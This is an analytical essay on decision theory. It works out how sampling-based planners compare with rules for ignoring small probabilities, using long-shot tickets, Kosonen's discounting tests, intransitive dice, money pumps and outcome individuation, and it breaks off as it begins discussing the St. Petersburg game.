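Suppose a planner can buy a ticket that costs 5 units of utility and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000,000. The ticket's expected utility is 100, so buying it gains 95 on average. An expected-utility maximiser would buy it, but a planner that ignores every chance below 1% would not. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an essay on Pascal's mugging, looks for a principled way to set such a cut-off but concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

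A planner with 100 draws misses the win with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The planner then judges the ticket worthless and refuses it. In the other 1% of runs, the sample nearly always contains exactly one win, so the planner values the ticket at 1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000, a hundred times its true value, and buys it.

| Draws | Chance that the sample contains a win | Estimated value of the ticket after exactly one win |
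| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 6,932 | 50% | 144 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 33 |

The majority choice changes from refusing to buying at 6,932 draws. A single win justifies the price at every budget in the table, since even the lowest estimate is well above 5.

Estimating the chance of a win accurately takes far more draws than finding one. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, measure the difficulty by the *relative error*, the standard deviation of a single draw divided by the probability being estimated. For simple counting it is √((1 − p)/p), which is about 100 for this ticket. To be within a fraction ε of the right answer, except with probability α, it is enough to take

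n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × ε² × α)

draws. An estimate within 10% of the true chance, with 95% confidence, would by this formula need about 20 million draws. The formula is conservative and a few million would probably do, but that is still hundreds of times the number needed for an even chance of sampling one win.

### Why the average estimate is still correct

The planner refuses the ticket 99% of the time, but its estimates aren't too low on average. Each draw has expected utility EU(X), and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

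E[Û] = [EU(X) + … + EU(X)] ÷ n = n × EU(X) ÷ n = EU(X).

The sample average is therefore *unbiased* for any number of draws, as long as the expected utility is finite. With 100 draws, the possible estimates for the ticket are:

| Wins in the sample | Probability | Estimate | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.005% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.990% | 10,000 | 99.0 |
| 2 | 0.005% | 20,000 | 1.0 |

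Larger numbers of wins add less than 0.01, and the total is 100, but the median estimate is zero. A choice depends only on whether the estimate is above or below the price, so an estimate of 10,000 can't make up for 99 refusals. The planner therefore neglects the rare win in its typical choices, even though its average estimate gives the win exactly the right weight.

The proof requires the planner to fix the number of draws in advance. Suppose a planner draws once from a fair gamble between +1 and −1, stops if the result is −1, and otherwise draws once more. Its final average is −1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and +1 a quarter of the time. The expected estimate is −0.25, although the gamble is worth 0. Tree-search programs that give fewer draws to options with bad early results can be biased in this way. They also choose less reliably when outcomes vary widely. Kim and colleagues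 tested one such method on two options that each had a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise lost about 30 or about 70. With a poorly chosen constant c, it picked the better option only 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

Choosing the highest estimate also introduces a bias, even when each estimate is unbiased. If the planner with 100 draws values refusal at 0 and buying at the estimate minus 5, its highest estimate averages about 99.95. But it buys in only 1% of runs, so its choices are worth 0.95 on average. The same bias can affect planners that search for the best plan on a set of sampled scenarios, because the winning plan may suit only that sample. *DESPOT* (2016) treats this as overfitting, and its planner penalises complicated plans to counter it. This penalty may stop the planner from relying on a lucky sample, but it can't add outcomes missing from the sample.

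### Shared and separate draws

With *shared draws*, a planner samples one set of possible states of the world and tests every option on all of them. With *separate draws*, it samples independently for each option. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) uses shared draws. Its simulator has no random number generator of its own, so the program fixes a list of random numbers in advance and reuses it for every plan. Ng and Jordan contrast this with an earlier method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, which simulates the consequences of different actions independently.

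Sharing draws has no effect on the long-shot offer, because refusing it has a certain result, but it matters when both options are risky. Suppose ticket X is the long shot, and ticket Y wins on the same number but also pays an extra 1 in every case. With shared draws, Y's average is 1 higher in every sample, so the planner always picks Y. With separate draws, the planner picks X whenever X's sample contains more wins, which happens in about 1% of runs with 100 draws.

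Increasing the budget at first makes this mistake more common. With 10,000 draws, each ticket's sample contains one win on average, and X's has more wins than Y's about 35% of the time. The planner would need hundreds of millions of draws to reliably detect the difference of 1. The reason is that the variance of the estimated difference between two options A and B is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)] ÷ n

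with shared draws, while separate draws lose the covariance term. When two options tend to do well in the same states, the covariance is positive and sharing reduces the noise. For opposite bets, such as red and black at roulette, it is negative and sharing increases the noise.

Sharing draws across options makes the misses coincide without changing the chance of missing any one outcome. If ten tickets all win on the same number, a planner with 100 shared draws sees either all of them win or none, so it buys one in about 1% of runs. With 100 separate draws for each ticket, it has ten chances to sample a win and buys a ticket in about 9.5% of runs. Someone selling long shots to a planner that uses separate draws could therefore improve their chance of a sale by offering the same gamble under ten names.

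Liu and colleagues compared versions of their program with and without shared states. The versions with shared states chose the best fruit more often, but they also usually had more draws and processed them in overlapping batches. With only eight draws per action, or 16 to 48 in total, they did about as well as the simpler version with 50. This suggests that sharing and batching together reduce the number of draws needed, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from sharing.

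### The difference from a deterministic rule

Expected utility, naive discounting, tail discounting and the median are deterministic, so apart from ties, each always gives the same answer to the same choice. An agent that follows one of them and faces the long-shot offer 1,000 times buys the ticket every time or never, while a planner that takes 100 fresh draws each time buys it about 10 times. Moving a cut-off can reproduce the planner's majority choice but not its 1% acceptance rate.

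As with the mugger's promise, raising the prize barely changes this rate. After sampling one win, the planner buys the ticket if the prize is above 500, while an expected-utility maximiser buys it only if the prize is above 50,000. With a prize of 1,000, the ticket is a bad buy, but the planner still accepts it 1% of the time, so its mistakes aren't always overly cautious.

The planner also differs from naive discounting with a randomly varying cut-off. Such a rule would sometimes count the win, but it would then value the original ticket at 100. If the price rose from 5 to 200, someone following the rule would never buy. The planner would still buy in 1% of runs, because its estimate is 10,000 when it samples a win.

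A planner can become deterministic by reusing the same sample. Ng and Jordan point out that once their program has fixed its scenarios, the estimated value of each plan no longer varies. If many planners each kept their own 100 scenarios, about one in a hundred would have a win in its sample and always accept the long-shot offer, while the others would always refuse it. Each would in effect maximise expected utility with the wrong probabilities, giving every sampled scenario a probability of 1/100 and everything else zero. Two planners with the same utilities, simulator and budget could therefore always make opposite choices about the same offer.

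## Testing the planner against each rule

Kosonen distinguishes the discounting rules using a few choices in which the rules differ from each other or a rule is inconsistent with itself. Simple probability shows how often a sampling planner would pick each option in the same choices. The frequencies below are calculated this way and don't appear in her thesis. An option "wins" a run if its average is higher than the other's. Most of the examples use 50 draws, which gives an effective threshold of 1.4%, so the sample usually includes an outcome with a 2% probability and usually misses one with a 1% probability.

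### Raising a prize

Naive, lexical and baseline state discounting all rank the running example below the poorer prospect, which pays $10 instead of $100 on number 50.

A planner that uses the same draws for both prospects can't make this mistake. The prospects differ only on number 50, so they tie unless the sample includes that number, in which case the original has the higher average. With 50 draws, this happens in 39.5% of runs. Likewise, an option that is at least as good as another in every state never gets a lower average.

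With separate draws, the poorer prospect sometimes wins by luck. For a single draw from each prospect, the chances are:

- original wins: 0.49 × 0.49 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 26.0%
- poorer wins: 0.50 × 0.49 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 25.5%

The other 48.5% of runs are ties. With 50 draws from each prospect, the original wins about 62% of runs and the poorer one about 35%.

The flaw in naive discounting shows up in the runs where neither single draw is a $100 prize. In those runs the poorer prospect wins slightly more often, by 25.3% to 24.7%, because its chance of $10 is higher. Naive discounting in effect counts only these runs. The planner's majority choice also depends on the runs that contain a $100 prize, and the original wins enough of those to reverse the result.

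Statisticians call one random quantity *statistically preferred* to another if it is more likely to turn out higher than lower. With one draw per option, the planner most often chooses the statistically preferred option. With more draws, it most often chooses the option whose sample average is statistically preferred.

With separate draws, this majority choice never goes against stochastic dominance. Suppose Y competes with an independent copy of itself, so each wins equally often. Replacing one copy with a prospect X that stochastically dominates Y can't lower that side's chance of winning or raise the other side's. X's average over n draws also dominates Y's, so the argument works for any number of draws. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) derives the single-draw version from a 1984 result by Fishburn.

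With shared draws the guarantee disappears. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) notes that stochastic dominance doesn't generally imply statistical preference, and that it depends on how the two quantities vary together. Two tickets on the same random number from 1 to 100 show how badly this can go:

- Ticket X pays $1 on number 1, $2 on number 2 and so on up to $99 on number 99, then $101 on number 100.
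- Ticket Y pays one dollar more than X on each of the first 99 numbers, and $1 on number 100.

Tickets X and Y each give a 1% chance of every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $99, and the remaining 1% chance pays $101 on X and $100 on Y, so X stochastically dominates Y. But Y pays more than X on every number except 100. A planner with 50 shared draws therefore picks Y whenever none of them is number 100, which happens 60.5% of the time. Sharing draws prevents one kind of dominance failure but allows this one.

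### Going round in a circle

Pairwise state discounting produced cyclic preferences among three options: A pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 otherwise. Their expected utilities are 20 for A, 10 for B and 10.99 for C. With 50 shared draws, a planner's evaluation of the options depends on which of the two winning numbers its sample contains.

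| Winning numbers in the sample | Share of samples | Ranking by average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 36.4% | B, C, A |
| Only number 1 | 24.1% | C, A, B |
| Only number 2 | 24.1% | A, B, C |
| Both | 15.4% | A, C, B |

The rows add up to A beating B in 63.6% of samples, B beating C in 60.5%, and C beating A in 60.5%. The majority choices form the same circle as under pairwise state discounting. The circle remains with separate draws, though C then beats A only 53% of the time.

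The circle appears only when one counts across samples, since each sample's row in the table is an ordinary ranking. The same can happen in an election, where every voter has a consistent ranking but the majority doesn't. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) describes the effect for a rule that compares options state by state, using an example with three equally likely states. That rule makes the same choices as the majority of runs with one shared draw.

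The circle exists for every shared budget from 35 to 68 draws. With fewer than 35, the planner usually misses both winning numbers, and its majority ranking is B, C, A. From 69 draws upwards, A usually beats both B and C. The order of B and C takes much longer to settle because their expected utilities are close. C usually beats B with 69 to 110 draws. At 111 draws, a single $1,000 prize only raises C's average to $10, level with B, and B leads again until 167 draws. C then regains the lead, and the two keep changing places until well past 500 draws. The effective threshold can't predict these changes on its own because it only gives the chance of sampling a prize, not whether one prize is enough to win.

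If the planner compares all three options on one shared sample, it picks A in 39.5% of runs, B in 36.4% and C in 24.1%. With separate draws, the figures are about 47%, 22% and 31%. The planner no longer resembles state discounting here, because the pairwise version of that rule gives no answer and the set-dependent version switches from B to A if C is withdrawn. With shared draws, withdrawing C moves all of the planner's C choices to A, which raises A's rate from 39.5% to 63.6% and leaves B's at 36.4%.

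The circle is further evidence that the planner isn't just maximising expected utility with random error. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines *weak stochastic transitivity* as the condition that if an agent chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least half the time. The planner violates this condition, but an expected-utility maximiser whose errors are equally likely to favour either option would satisfy it, because the option it chooses most often always has the higher expected utility.

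### Non-transitive dice

Mathematicians studied such circles long before anyone applied them to planners. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) traces the idea to a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła, who found three independent random quantities where the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first. Bradley Efron later designed a set of four dice with the same property, and Martin Gardner made them famous in 1970.

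A simple set of three, due to Moser, opens Buhler, Graham and Hales (2018), in *Maximally Nontransitive Dice*. Each die has three equally likely values:

- Die A: 2, 6, 7
- Die B: 1, 5, 9
- Die C: 3, 4, 8

All three dice average 5, so they have equal expected utility. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. If a planner draws once from each die in a pair and picks the higher, its majority choices therefore form a cycle.

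The dice also distinguish the one-draw planner from an agent that ranks prospects by their medians. The two agree when one option is a sure sum. The planner picks a gamble over a sure $10 in most runs if and only if the gamble pays more than $10 more than half the time, which means, ties aside, that its median is above $10. But dice A, B and C have medians of 6, 5 and 4, so the median rule ranks A above C, while the planner usually picks C. For larger budgets, the comparison with a sure sum depends on the median of the sample average, which equals the prospect's own median when n is 1 and approaches its expected utility as n grows.

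With two rolls of each die, the circle reverses direction. Buhler and colleagues show that the pattern changes several more times before it settles at nine rolls into the order A, B, C, with no circle. Die A has one low value and two higher ones, so its total tends to be above average slightly more than half the time. Die C has one high value and two lower ones, so its total tends to be below average. When options have equal expected utility, a planner that samples a fairly large number of outcomes can therefore still favor the one whose unusual results are bad.

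Buhler and colleagues prove that for any number of dice, there is a set for which every possible pattern of wins and losses comes up infinitely often as the number of rolls increases. This requires the dice to have equal averages, because if two dice have different averages, the same one wins from some number of rolls onwards. Sums of many rolls are approximately normally distributed, and *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) proves that among independent normal quantities, the one with the higher mean is always more likely to be larger, which makes a circle impossible. Kosonen's options have different expected utilities, so their circle had to disappear eventually.

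A circle of majority choices is a fact about long-run frequencies, and it doesn't say how often three actual choices will contradict each other. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, calculated this for an agent that draws once from each option and takes fresh draws for every pair. The chance that its three choices form a circle, in either direction, is at most 8/27, or about 30%. Their worst case, with the options relabelled, is:

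- a sure $2,
- a 1/3 chance of $4, and otherwise $1,
- a 2/3 chance of $3, and otherwise nothing.

The sure sum beats the second option 2/3 of the time, the second beats the third 5/9 of the time, and the third beats the sure sum 2/3 of the time. Ignoring ties, the bound applies to any number of separate draws, because an average of n draws is itself a random quantity.

The bound is slightly higher for shared draws. Rubinstein and Segal also show that if an agent picks a complete ranking of the options at random for each comparison, its choices form a circle at most 1/3 of the time. A shared sample produces such a ranking. Kosonen's three options come close to both bounds. With 50 draws and a fresh sample for each pair, the planner's choices form a circle about 29% of the time with shared draws and 27% with separate draws.

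An agent with fixed circular preferences can never settle on an option, which is a standard reason for thinking that such preferences need revising. Rubinstein and Segal argue that this is a weaker objection to an agent that samples, because its three comparisons usually produce a consistent ranking. Their defence is less convincing when there are many options. If many options are all equally good, the comparisons almost certainly contain a circle that includes every option. But a planner that averages each option's sampled outcomes once and picks the option with the highest average can always settle on one, however many there are.

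### Diluting a terrible gamble

Stochastic and tail discounting violate Independence in Kosonen's example of a 50-50 gamble between gaining $1 and losing $1,000,000. A planner following either rule rejects the gamble on its own but accepts a 2% chance of it when the other 98% of the probability is on gaining $1.

Offered the gamble on its own, a planner with 50 draws takes it only if all 50 are gains, which has a chance of about one in a quadrillion. In the diluted version, one number in 100 brings the loss, one brings the gamble's $1 gain, and the other 98 pay $1 under both options. With shared draws, the option with the gamble wins if the sample contains the gain and misses the loss:

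0.99⁵⁰ − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 24%.

The two options tie in another 36% of runs, when the sample misses both numbers. With dilution, the planner prefers the gamble about a quarter of the time, whereas without it the planner would almost never take the gamble. As with stochastic and tail discounting, the size of the loss doesn't affect these frequencies, even at a billion dollars.

The planner accepts for a different reason, though. With shared draws, the 98 numbers on which the options agree cancel out, so only draws from the other 2% affect the choice. On average, one draw in 50 comes from that 2%, so the planner in effect judges the gamble on one draw instead of 50. A single draw from an even gamble is a gain half the time.

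| Gamble's chance of the loss | Draws | Gamble wins alone | Wins diluted | Ties diluted | Loses diluted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 shared | 1 in a quadrillion | 24% | 36% | 39% |
| 50% | 50 separate | 1 in a quadrillion | 38% | 22% | 39% |
| 50% | 10 separate | 1 in 1,024 | 17% | 74% | 10% |
| 25% | 50 shared | 1 in 1.8 million | 41% | 36% | 22% |

In Kosonen's own case with shared draws (first row), the planner's majority choice doesn't change. At every budget above one, the option with the gamble still loses more runs than it wins. For a full reversal, the gain has to be more likely than the loss. If the chance of loss is 25% instead of 50%, the gamble is still a terrible bet and the planner almost never takes it alone, but the diluted version wins nearly twice as often as it loses.

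When the planner samples the two options separately, the original gamble is enough to reverse its preference. At every budget from 2 to 48 draws, not counting ties, the planner usually rejects the gamble alone and usually prefers it diluted. The safer option, without the gamble, pays nothing 2% of the time, while the option with the gamble incurs the loss only 1% of the time, so the safer option's sample is more likely to include a disappointing draw.

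### Whether an exploiter can profit

Kosonen's money pump works on an agent that starts with the diluted gamble and expects an offer to swap the gamble for nothing if the 2% event occurs. Under stochastic or tail discounting, the agent pays a small fee to cancel that offer, although it could have refused the swap.

If the agent is instead a planner that uses 50 shared draws and correctly predicts its later choice, it pays a one-cent fee in 24% of attempts. In the runs that were previously ties, the fee makes paying the worse option.

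The exploiter loses money because the pump is profitable only if the victim's choice is predictable, and the planner's choice is not. In the other 76% of attempts the planner declines, and if the 2% event then occurs, the exploiter has to take over a gamble worth about −$500,000. This costs the exploiter an average of about $7,600 per attempt, in return for a quarter of a cent in fees.

Other schemes don't have this weakness. Kosonen also describes a reversed pump, aimed at *myopic* agents, which ignore what they will choose later. With the same numbers, the planner starts without the gamble, and the exploiter sells it the version with the gamble for a cent. If the 2% event occurs, the exploiter offers to take the gamble back, and the planner almost always agrees, ending up with what it had at the start, minus a cent. A myopic planner with 50 shared draws is exploited this way in 24% of attempts,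 and the exploiter loses nothing when the planner declines.

A planner that predicts its later choice can see that it would be paying for a prospect it already has. If it uses the same draws to evaluate both copies of the prospect, it always chooses the cheaper one. When it samples each copy separately, the two averages usually differ, so the more expensive copy can look better, and the planner pays the cent in about 35% of attempts.

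Kosonen's pump for Continuity exploits the jump in value at a fixed probability threshold. Suppose an agent has a 1.98% chance of $1,000, and the exploiter offers to raise it to 2% for $5, though the increase is worth only 20 cents in expectation. Under naive or stochastic discounting with a threshold of 2%, the value of the prospect jumps from $0 to $20, so the agent pays. A planner with 50 shared draws has no sharp threshold to exploit, and it pays only if its sample contains the extra 0.02% chance, which happens in 1% of runs. With separate draws, it pays about 35% of the time, mostly because the two samples differ by chance.

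An exploiter can earn money more reliably from the circle among A, B and C. It starts with a planner that holds A and offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a cent for each swap and repeating any offer the planner turns down. If the planner takes 50 fresh shared draws for each offer, a full lap takes about five offers on average and earns the exploiter three cents. But the exploiter would gain more by stopping after the second swap, having traded B, worth 10, for A, worth 20.

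But an exploiter doesn't need the circle to get A. A planner that holds A accepts B in 36% of direct offers, so repeatedly offering B will eventually work, without going through C. Repeated offers also work against any agent whose choice between two options varies from one occasion to the next, including one that maximises expected utility with random error.

If the planner keeps one sample and uses it for every comparison, it gets a single ranking of the options. It will never pay to go round in a circle as long as it sticks to that ranking, though it could still be wrong about which option is best. Adding new draws to the old ones also helps, because each repeated offer then enlarges the sample. Even a little memory makes circles somewhat rarer. Rubinstein and Segal show that if an agent carries its latest draw over to the next comparison, its three choices form a circle at most 1/4 of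 the time, down from 8/27.

### Where each match holds

The closest rule depends on how the planner samples, and no variant matches a discounting rule on every test.

| Planner | Closest rule | Where the match holds | Where it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh shared draws | Pairwise state discounting | Never picks an option that is worse in some states and better in none, except in a tie; majority choices can form a circle | Still chooses when all three options are available; usually picks the better prospect when separate generators decide the payoffs |
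| Fresh separate draws | Stochastic or tail discounting | Majority choices respect stochastic dominance; diluting a terrible gamble can make it the majority choice | Majority choices can form a circle; pays for a copy of what it already has |
| One fresh draw per option | Median | Same majority choice when the alternative is a sure sum | Ranks Moser's dice in a circle |
| One shared sample, kept for every choice | Expected utility with altered probabilities | Consistent ranking, so no circle to exploit | Treats every outcome missing from the sample as impossible; another planner's sample can give the opposite ranking |
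| Very large budget, shared or separate | Expected utility | Usually picks the option with the higher expected utility | Can favour one of two equally good options, and which one can depend on the budget |
| Any of these with fresh draws | Naive, lexical or baseline state discounting | Usually refuses a long shot whose chance is well below the threshold | Never makes the poorer version of the running example its majority choice |

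## How the grouping of outcomes changes what is ignored

The tests so far used numbered lists of outcomes, so the probability of each outcome was clear. In other settings, someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. A car crash can be one outcome or thousands, depending on whether the description includes the road, the minute and the injuries. If the descriptions are detailed enough, the probability of every outcome falls below the threshold. Kosonen calls this the *outcome individuation problem*.

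One of her examples is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk over the next 100 years is 1 in 6. A century has about 877,000 hours, so if the risk is spread evenly, the chance in any given hour is about 1 in 5 million. Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 therefore includes catastrophe if the whole century is treated as one outcome, but excludes it if each hour is listed separately.

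Beckstead and Thomas describe a case in which the devil offers a 50% chance of ten years of happy life. If the ten years count as a single outcome, a fixed-threshold rule recommends accepting. If each way the ten years could go counts as a separate outcome, the probability of each falls below the threshold, and the rule is indifferent to the offer.

State discounting has the same problem. Kosonen considers a division into three states: a catastrophe happens whatever the agent does, no catastrophe happens whatever the agent does, or the agent's action prevents one. If the third state has a tiny probability, the agent ignores it. But a division by utility splits the third state into many smaller ones, because catastrophes at different times differ in value. The agent could then ignore all of these smaller states, even if it were very likely to prevent a catastrophe.

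### Why sampling is insensitive to fine descriptions

The difference is clearest in Pruss's lottery, which pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to N. If N is 999,998, there are a million equally likely results. Each result's probability is below Buffon's cut-off, so naive discounting removes them all and its formula becomes zero divided by zero. The lottery's expected value is (N − 1) ÷ 2, just under $500,000.

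A planner that draws 50 samples misses at least 999,950 of the million results, yet its estimate is within $41,000 of the right answer about two-thirds of the time. Missing a particular prize, such as $612,345, does no harm because the sample can contain others of similar size.

Splitting an outcome with probability p into several versions with the same utility does not change the distribution of the planner's estimates, because the chance of drawing that utility is still p. If the versions differ from the original by at most δ in utility, each sample's average changes by at most δ. A more detailed description can therefore change a decision only when the options' estimated utilities are close.

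The same holds for risks. Suppose an option can lead to disaster by a thousand separate routes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and at most one of them can happen. The total risk is 10%, so a planner with 50 draws samples at least one disaster with probability

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

The planner has only a 0.5% chance of sampling any particular route to disaster, but a typical sample contains about five disasters, usually by five different routes. The planner doesn't have to recognise that these are the same kind of event, because each one lowers the average.

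This works less well if one route is much worse than the others. Suppose 999 of the routes each lead to a loss of 100 and the last leads to a loss of 10 billion. The expected loss is then about 1,000,010, of which the last route accounts for 1,000,000. The planner still nearly always samples some disaster, but it misses the worst one in 99.5% of runs. Its chance of sampling a loss of at least a given size depends on the total probability of all losses that large or larger.

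Stochastic and tail discounting also use cumulative probabilities, so they are unaffected by how finely outcomes are described. Kosonen points out that describing outcomes in more detail doesn't change their order from worst to best.

The planner and tail discounting treat outcomes differently when they are improbable but not extreme. Kosonen argues that human extinction in the near future probably falls in the middle of the range of possible futures, because much better and much worse futures are both reasonably likely. Tail discounting would then count even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction. But if two options differ only in a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, a planner with 50 shared draws finds no difference between them in 99.995% of runs.

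### Planners that build in a grouping

Instead of sampling, some planners list possible branches of the future and discard the unlikely ones. The individuation problem then returns, because what they discard depends on how they divide the outcomes. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 1,000 and a 10% risk of disaster is split evenly among a thousand routes. The planner discards every route and treats the risk as zero. If its tree first divides into "something goes wrong" and "nothing goes wrong", the bad branch has a probability of 10% and the planner keeps it, at least until it divides that branch further. With just ten fair coin tosses, the planner would discard every possible sequence, because each of the 1,024 has a probability just below 1 in 1,000.

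Keeping only the most likely branches can be worse. Suppose a plan has one way to succeed, with a probability of 1%, and 990 ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.1%. The most likely branch is success. A planner that keeps only that branch therefore predicts success, although the plan fails 99% of the time.

Discarding a branch can also affect other decisions. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that excluding a state changes the expected value of every act the state is relevant to. An agent that gives a state zero probability won't take any bet on it, so a planner that has discarded the thousand routes would also refuse nearly free insurance against them.

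A simulator can also merge several states into one, and the effect depends on what it reports for the merged state. The earlier ticket costs 5 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000,000. Without merging, a planner with 50 draws buys it in about 0.5% of runs. If the simulator merges winning and losing and reports the average payoff, every draw returns 100 and the planner always buys, even with a single draw. If it reports the most common payoff instead, every draw returns zero and the planner never buys, however many draws it takes.

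The simulator's probabilities may depend on how the possibilities are listed. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) models a decision maker for whom they do. Each listed event has a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the total for the list. An event's weight need not equal the sum of the weights of its parts. Suppose a farmer gives "frost" a weight of 1 and "no frost" a weight of 99, so the probability of frost is 1%. If the farmer instead lists ten separate dates for the frost, each with a weight of 1, the total probability of frost rises to 10/109, or about 9%. The chance that a planner with 50 draws samples a frost then rises from 39% to 99%. The finer description makes the planner notice a risk it would usually have missed, whereas with a fixed cut-off it would hide the risk.

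### Single steps and whole courses of action

Planners also differ in how much of the future each draw covers. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that ends it. The risk over the whole task is about 9.5%. A planner that makes 50 draws has a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one accident if each draw simulates one step, and a 99% chance if each draw simulates the whole task.

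Simulating whole tasks also takes up to a thousand times as much computation, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Suppose an accident reduces utility by 10,000 units, and a precaution that prevents it reduces utility by 0.1 per step. The precaution is worth taking, since the expected loss without it is 1 per step. A planner that decides one step at a time, with 50 fresh draws for each, simulates up to 50,000 steps over the whole task. But it takes the precaution on only about five of the 1,000 steps, so the overall risk of an accident stays at about 9.5%.

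A planner that decides once, using 50 simulations of the whole task, also simulates up to 50,000 steps. Even one accident in its sample lowers the average by 200, while taking the precaution at every step lowers it by 100. The planner therefore takes the precaution at every step in 99% of runs.

Simulating the whole task helps only if the planner also chooses whether to take the precaution for the whole task. Suppose it simulates to the end but compares taking the precaution only on the next step with never taking it. With shared draws, the two options differ only if a simulated accident happens on that step, which again occurs in 0.5% of runs. With separate draws, each sample contains about five accidents, and the planner takes the precaution a little under half the time, almost entirely by chance.

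*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay defending the neglect of small probabilities, uses seat belts to discuss the same problem. It takes the risk of death from driving to be about 1 in a million per 500 miles and about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. The last column gives the number of draws a planner needs for an even chance of sampling at least one death.

| What the driver decides about | Chance of death | Draws needed |
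| --- | --- | --- |
| One mile | about 1 in 500 million | about 350 million |
| A 500-mile journey | 1 in 1 million | about 690,000 |
| A lifetime of driving | 1 in 100 | 69 |

A driver who ignored every chance below 1 in 100 million would wear a seat belt if deciding for the whole journey, but not if deciding mile by mile. The essay recommends adding up the risk and choosing a policy for the total.

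### The proposed repairs

Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if the agent has no preference between them. Sampling does this automatically, because only the utility of each draw enters the average. This grouping isn't enough for a fixed-threshold rule, because outcomes that differ even slightly in value stay separate. Extinction on one day differs slightly in value from extinction on the next, and every result of Pruss's lottery has a different value.

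She suggests that an agent could respond by lowering its threshold until some outcomes count, but this can produce a badly wrong value. Suppose the lottery is an urn with one ticket for each of the million results, and someone adds a second $7 ticket. The agent lowers its threshold to 2 in 1,000,001. Only the $7 result then counts, so the agent values the lottery at $7. The extra ticket barely changes a sampling planner's estimate of about $500,000.

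If every outcome has zero probability, any positive threshold excludes all of them. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a prospect that yields a random length of happy life between zero and one year, where any exact length has probability zero. A planner with 50 draws typically values this prospect within about two weeks of half a year.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining neighbouring outcomes until each group is probable enough to count. To test this, it sets a threshold of one in a million and compares a sure gain of 1 unit with two prospects:

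- A gives a 1 in 1.5 million chance of 10 million units and an equal chance of 1 unit.
- B gives a 1 in 1.5 million chance of 10 million units and an equal chance of 9 million.

If the agent combines the two prizes in each prospect, A and B both beat the sure unit. But the vast prize in A counts only because a trivial one lifts the group above the threshold. The essay therefore adds a *tolerance*, which lets the agent combine only payoffs of similar size, for example within a factor of ten. A is then worth nothing, and B still beats the sure unit.

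A sampling planner makes the same choices without a tolerance. With 693,000 draws, its effective threshold is one in a million. It prefers A to the sure unit in 37% of runs and B in 60%, so its majority choice is to refuse A and accept B. Drawing either of B's prizes once raises the average well above 1, but drawing A's small prize makes almost no difference. The planner in effect adds up the probabilities of all prizes large enough to beat the alternative with a single draw, so the grouping depends on the alternative.

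The essay also describes a case where its proposed fix, combining similar outcomes, fails. Two million payoffs are equally likely, and each is a hundred times the one before. No two are similar enough to combine, so the agent ignores them all. The essay acknowledges this but doubts that any theory handles the case well, since the expected value is many orders of magnitude away from almost every outcome. A planner with 50 draws still produces an estimate, roughly its largest sampled payoff divided by 50. On average, about 39,000 of the possible payoffs are larger than the largest one sampled, so the estimate is typically too low by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude.

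In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate in some cases or produces circular preferences. Sampling may not avoid this dilemma, since the planner's majority choices can also be circular.

Pruss proposes trimming whole policies instead of single decisions, so that small chances count if they come up often enough. In the 1,000-step task, his rule with ε = 1% ignores up to 0.5% of the probability at each end, so it ignores the accident when applied to one step but counts it when applied to the whole task. A planner that samples outcomes evaluates whole policies only if someone includes them among its options.

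Deciding how much a policy should cover can be hard. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, consider a risk that is negligible for each local group but almost certain to kill someone in the population. Judging each group separately treats a near-certain death as negligible. Judging the whole population avoids this, but a regulator assessing a new chemical would then have to consider its long-run effects and future decisions about other chemicals, which they think no ordinary agent could do. A sampling planner doesn't need to list these possibilities, but its simulator has to generate them at the right frequencies.

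The same question arises when several agents each control part of a policy. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. Firing has a small downside, so under state discounting nobody fires. Suppose there are 5,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a hit. If each operator takes 50 fresh draws and considers only their own system, about 5% of them (roughly 244) sample a hit and fire, which gives a 22% chance of stopping the asteroid. A single planner choosing for all 5,000 systems would almost always fire them all, and the chance of a hit would be over 99%.

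## Valuing the St. Petersburg game from a finite number of plays

Nicolaus Bernoulli first proposed neglecting small chances because of the St. Petersburg game, and the game is an extreme test for a sampling planner. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss k, the player wins 2^k, so the prize is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The expected winnings are

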